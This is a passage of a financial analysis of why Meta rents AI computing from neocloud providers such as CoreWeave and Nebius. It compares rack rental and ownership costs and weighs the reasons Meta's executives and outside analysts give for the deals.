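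| Firm total | $50.2 billion | $8.9 billion | 6.4% |
| Firm total plus the whole backstop | $65.2 billion | $11.9 billion | 8.5% |

The 6.4% figure understates the neoclouds' importance, because a year's fee pays for one year of computing while a year's capital expenditure buys machines that last for several. The $50.2 billion total is about 24% of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2025 and 2026 together, but that overstates the neoclouds' part because their fees also cover electricity, staff and profit. Their real share of Meta's new capacity is probably between the two percentages.

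"Reliance" is therefore too strong a word for Meta's computing as a whole, though it is more accurate for 2026 and 2027, when several of Meta's largest sites will still be under construction.

Adding the reported Google and Oracle figures would bring the total to about $95 billion, but nearly half of that would be conditional or known only from unnamed sources. Meta's $825 billion of commitments already includes the firm contracts and the backstop, so adding this total to it would count them twice.

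Cloud contracts also account for less of the growth in those commitments than some reports suggest. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li attributed a $107 billion increase to both cloud deals and infrastructure purchases. Meta's firm orders with CoreWeave and Nebius that quarter totaled $33 billion, less than a third of the increase.

### What Meta's executives have said

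Li said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the company would meet its needs "both by building our own infrastructure and contracting with third party cloud providers". Zuckerberg argued on the same call for more computing capacity but said little about where it should come from. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence arrived early. If it came later, Meta could use the extra capacity in its existing business, which he described as "compute-starved".

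In January 2026 Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked Meta whether it would need outside clouds only until Prometheus and its other new sites opened. Li replied that much of Meta's capital spending was for capacity that would open in 2027 or later, so it was signing cloud deals "to alleviate our current capacity constraints". She did not say that Meta would stop renting once the new sites opened. She said Meta considers cost, timing, scalability and how far it can configure the capacity to its needs when choosing between building and renting. Its own data centers are more efficient, easier to customize and a more reliable source of long-term supply, but cloud providers can be much faster, especially if they have "pre-staged capacity available".

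Mathivanan asked again in April whether the rented capacity had any advantage besides being available soon, such as taking over everyday work so that Meta could use its own sites for training. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Chad Heaton, a vice president of finance, answered that the contracts would start at various times in 2026 and 2027 and mainly support AI. The only advantage he gave was speed. In July, Li again told analysts that cloud deals were "really the fastest way" to add capacity for those two years.

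In July, Li also talked about flexibility when describing the joint ventures with Blue Owl and BlackRock, whose leases let Meta reconsider its needs "every four years". She did not claim the same benefit for the neocloud contracts. In April she had mentioned cloud deals shortly after promising "strategic flexibility", but she credited them with letting Meta "scale more quickly".

Speed is the only reason Meta has clearly given for renting from cloud providers. Other reasons come mostly from analysts or from the contracts. Some analysts' arguments favor building. Morningstar, for example, calls Meta's data centers a "multi-use asset" because Meta could sell computing it does not need.

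The executives' silence about other reasons is only weak evidence that those reasons didn't matter. A finance chief has little to gain from telling investors that a contract keeps spending out of the capital expenditure figure, or that it moves risk onto a supplier they already distrust.

### What one Nvidia rack costs to rent and to own

The cost of a single rack shows how much Meta may be paying for speed. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin, the generation that both CoreWeave and Nebius are supplying to Meta, in racks of 72 GPUs. The example below assumes each rack uses 200 kilowatts. A different figure would not change the comparison, because every cost in the example is proportional to power use.

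The rent and the equipment price come from ServerNews's report on the contracts Nebius signed in 2026. Those contracts may include other Nvidia systems, so the result is only approximate for Vera Rubin.

| Item | Amount for one rack | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $5.0 million a year | Nebius's third-quarter contracts, at $25 million a year per megawatt |
| Chips, servers and network | $7.9 million | 19 months of that rent, the time Nebius needs to recover its capital cost |
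| Building, power equipment and cooling | $2.8 million | Development cost of the El Paso campus |
| Electricity | $0.19 million a year | Assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, with a third extra for cooling and other equipment |
| Staff and repairs | $0.32 million a year | Assumed to be 4% of the equipment price |
| Financing | 6% a year | Assumed; close to the fixed rate on CoreWeave's March loan |
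| Useful life | 5 years for the equipment, 20 for the building | Assumed; the equipment has no resale value at the end |

The equipment costs about $1.88 million a year when spread over five years with interest. The building adds $0.24 million, and electricity, staff and repairs add $0.5 million. Owning the rack therefore costs about $2.6 million a year, little more than half the rent. An owner would recover the price of the equipment with interest after about two years.

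The equipment price used here is probably somewhat high, because Nebius's capital cost may already include part of the cost of the building. Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's campus in Abilene implies about $7.6 million per rack for equipment and building together. At that price, owning a rack would cost less than $2 million a year.

Meta almost certainly pays less than $5 million per rack, since it orders in bulk for five years and Nebius's figure comes from contracts of one to three years. If Meta pays $3.6 million, or 28% less, an owner would need about three years to recover the price of the equipment. Renting for five years would cost the same as owning only if Meta's discount were nearly half.

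Owning could become less attractive if the equipment becomes outdated sooner than expected or stands idle. The table shows the owner's cost per year of actual use, in millions of dollars.

| Useful life of the equipment | Always in use | In use 75% of the time | In use half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 years | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 5 years | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 years | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

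Meta's large orders are take-or-pay, so it pays the same for a rented rack whether or not it uses it. Low use therefore raises the cost per hour of use by the same proportion for rented and owned racks, and gives Meta no reason to prefer its neocloud contracts. A customer that could rent a rack only when needed, at a rate of $5 million a year, would do better than an owner whose rack lasted five years and stood idle half the time.

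Some idle time is normal. According to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, Meta plans to make Muse cheaper to run partly by making better use of off-peak capacity. This implies that some machines are underused at off-peak times.

### Getting buildings and power sooner

Renting looks more reasonable once the delay in building is counted. Suppose Meta could have its own rack running in two years, or rent one now for five years at $3.6 million a year. Renting would cost $18 million, while waiting and then owning a rack for the remaining three years would cost about $7.9 million. Meta would therefore pay about $10 million more for two extra years of use, or about $5 million a year. Nebius's other customers pay the same rate on shorter contracts, so the price is high but in line with the market.

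Meta's advertising results give some indication of whether the early capacity is worth it. In April, Li told investors that Meta had extended a system that sends ad requests to models needing more computing when it predicts that a sale or other response is more likely. This raised conversion rates, the share of people who respond as the advertiser hopes, by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

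Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense. At that rate, a 3.5% increase in ad revenue would cover the $8.9 billion a year of firm neocloud fees. An increase of between 1% and 1.7%, depending on Meta's discount, would cover the extra cost of renting instead of owning. Gains of this size are plausible, although a higher conversion rate does not raise revenue by the same percentage and Meta will use much of the capacity for other things.

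The timetables also support Li's explanation. Nebius planned to install the machines for its first Meta contract within three months, while Hyperion will take at least four years from the start of construction. Meta's problem seems to be a shortage of finished sites more than the price of electricity. Li told Meta's analysts in January that the cost of producing energy was "not a near-term bottleneck", although it could become one.

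Speed is a less convincing reason for the March 2026 orders. Nebius's dedicated capacity will start about a year after Meta ordered it, so it was hardly "pre-staged" in the way Li described. Renting is still faster than building on an empty site, but each month of delay reduces that advantage. In April, Li called the timing of cloud deliveries "a big one" among the uncertainties in Meta's expenses for the year. Renting also saves less time where Meta already has suitable buildings to convert, as with Prometheus.

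Speed doesn't explain why the contracts last so long either, because Meta will still be paying CoreWeave in 2032, years after El Paso and Hyperion are due to open. The most likely reason is that the suppliers need long contracts to repay their loans. Meta wants the first two years most and accepts the later ones to get them.

### Getting Nvidia's newest chips

A startup might rent because it cannot buy enough of the latest chips, but that is a much less plausible reason for Meta, which buys from Nvidia directly. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was installing new Nvidia systems of its own, along with AMD chips and more than 1 GW of chips it is developing with Broadcom.

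Neoclouds may get the newest systems working sooner than Meta can. CoreWeave says it was the first AI cloud provider to run a Vera Rubin system, and Nebius linked Meta's backstop to access to its early deployments. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it may also prefer to spread its chips among many customers, including neoclouds it has invested in. Meta could then get more chips by renting as well as buying. No published evidence shows that Nvidia gave Meta's suppliers chips it would have refused Meta.

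Even if early access to Vera Rubin was part of the deal, that access is worth most at the start. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of chips about once a year. Meta will still be paying for Vera Rubin in 2031, when it will be several generations old if that pace continues.

Chips also need a building that can power and cool them. A neocloud's advantage is that it can supply both together, so early access is hard to separate from the speed that Li describes.

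### Keeping options open

Meta does not know how much computing it will need after 2027. Li told Meta's investors in July that by then the company would "have turned over a lot of cards". Renting often makes sense with this kind of uncertainty, because a customer can stop renting when its needs change.

Meta's neocloud contracts are poorly suited to that purpose. If Meta no longer needed the capacity at the end of 2028, it would still owe CoreWeave and Nebius almost $30 billion, about three-fifths of the firm total. It might recover some of this if a supplier found another customer, but it has no published right to cancel simply because it no longer needs the capacity.

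Building can be more flexible than renting, because a five-year order for running servers fixes the building, the chips and the payments at once. Li said in April that if Meta needed less capacity than it expected, it could bring new capacity online more slowly or cut its spending in later years. Meta can do this at its own sites because it can put up a building before deciding how many chips to buy. Li described this approach in October 2025, saying Meta was "staging data center sites" so that it could add capacity quickly later.

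The better argument for flexibility is that renting lets Meta add capacity as its needs grow. Meta got an option to expand its first large CoreWeave order and used it six months later. Such an option is valuable to Meta because, in Li's words, it has "continued to underestimate our compute needs". The contracts also have an end date, so Meta will not have to find a use for the machines after 2032.

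If flexibility had been the main aim, however, Meta would probably have asked for shorter contracts, like the one- to three-year ones Nebius sells to other customers. These would have cost more per year, but Meta could have left around the time its own campuses opened.

### Spreading the payments

The firm neocloud contracts would cover about 1,800 racks at $5 million a year each, or about 2,500 at $3.6 million. Buying that many racks and buildings to house them would cost roughly $19 billion to $26 billion at the prices in the example. Meta's free cash flow was only $11.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have had to borrow more or use its reserves to add these purchases.

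Renting makes Meta's capital expenditure and free cash flow look better in the years when it is building most, but it is less clear that Meta rents for this reason. When Li was asked in April how far Meta would let spending reduce its free cash flow, she said the company was not "optimizing for a specific cash flow level this year".

Meta could also have afforded to build this capacity itself. It had $82.4 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, AlphaSense reports, and its debt had not grown since June. Li said in July that Meta preferred "cost efficient long duration sources of capital" for AI infrastructure. Bonds and the joint ventures fit that description better than five-year cloud contracts do. Like the cloud contracts, the ventures spread out payments, but they also let Meta keep the chips.

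Neoclouds pay more to borrow than Meta does and pass the cost on to their customers, but the effect on rent is modest. Raising the interest rate in the example from 6% to 7.5%, the top of the range for CoreWeave's proposed new loan, adds about $110,000 a year to the cost of a rack and its building. Even at 16%, the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds in October, the extra cost is about $770,000, or 15% of the $5 million rent. At that rent, most of the gap between renting and owning must come from the supplier's other costs, its profit and the shortage of capacity.

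Prepayments could undermine the whole explanation. Under the contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter, qualifying customers paid more than the full capital cost in advance. A customer on those terms spends as much at the start as a buyer would. Meta's prepayments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far its payments are spread over time.

### Passing on the risk

Neoclouds take on some of the construction risk, because late delivery reduces or postpones their revenue. If steel or transformers become more expensive after signing, the neocloud would normally absorb the increase unless the contract lets it pass the increase on. Meta bears such increases itself on its own projects, as the rise in its April spending forecast showed.

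Even if a supplier covers the cost of a delay, Meta would still lack the machines and could have to postpone a training run or a product. CoreWeave's weak finances add another risk, because its failure would cause Meta a much longer interruption than the failure of a contractor at one of Meta's own sites.

Meta bears most of the risk that the chips become obsolete, even though the supplier owns them when the contract ends. A tenant paying $3.6 million a year would pay $18 million over five years for a rack that costs about $13 million to own and run for that period. If the supplier's costs are similar, it will have recovered all of them before it gets the rack back.

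The supplier bears the uncertainty about the rack's value after five years, but taking on that risk is worth little. If an owner could sell the rack for $1 million at that point, its yearly cost would fall by less than $200,000.

Meta has also taken on other companies' risks in the same period. It promised to buy the capacity Nebius cannot sell, and to compensate its partners if Hyperion or El Paso loses too much value. It would not have agreed to either if its main aim were to get rid of risk. Meta seems willing to accept financial risk in return for capacity or better terms, and its strong credit allows it to do so.

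### How Microsoft's position differs

Microsoft also rents from neoclouds, so Meta's reasons for renting cannot all be unique to Meta. Microsoft has built data centers for its cloud business for many years, yet its contract with Nebius is slightly larger than Meta's firm orders there. Microsoft's example supports the view that even the largest builders cannot open sites fast enough.

Microsoft has also blamed late delivery by neoclouds for spending less than it planned. Such delays would reduce its capital expenditure only if Microsoft counts some rented capacity as capital expenditure or buys chips for the neoclouds' buildings. Meta appears to treat most of its cloud contracts as services, so keeping payments out of capital expenditure may benefit Meta more than it benefits Microsoft.

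The bigger difference is how the two companies use the machines. Microsoft runs a public cloud and can rent the capacity to its own customers, so it can earn revenue from a neocloud contract almost as soon as the servers start. If one customer leaves, Microsoft already has the sales force and software to find another.

Meta has no established business of that kind. It has to earn back its neocloud fees mainly through better advertising and products such as Muse, which AlphaSense lists among new AI businesses that could begin contributing revenue in 2027. Meta therefore takes more risk on its own products when it signs a five-year contract. But it can use spare machines for the ads and recommendations that already bring in nearly all its revenue, an option Microsoft doesn't have on the same scale.
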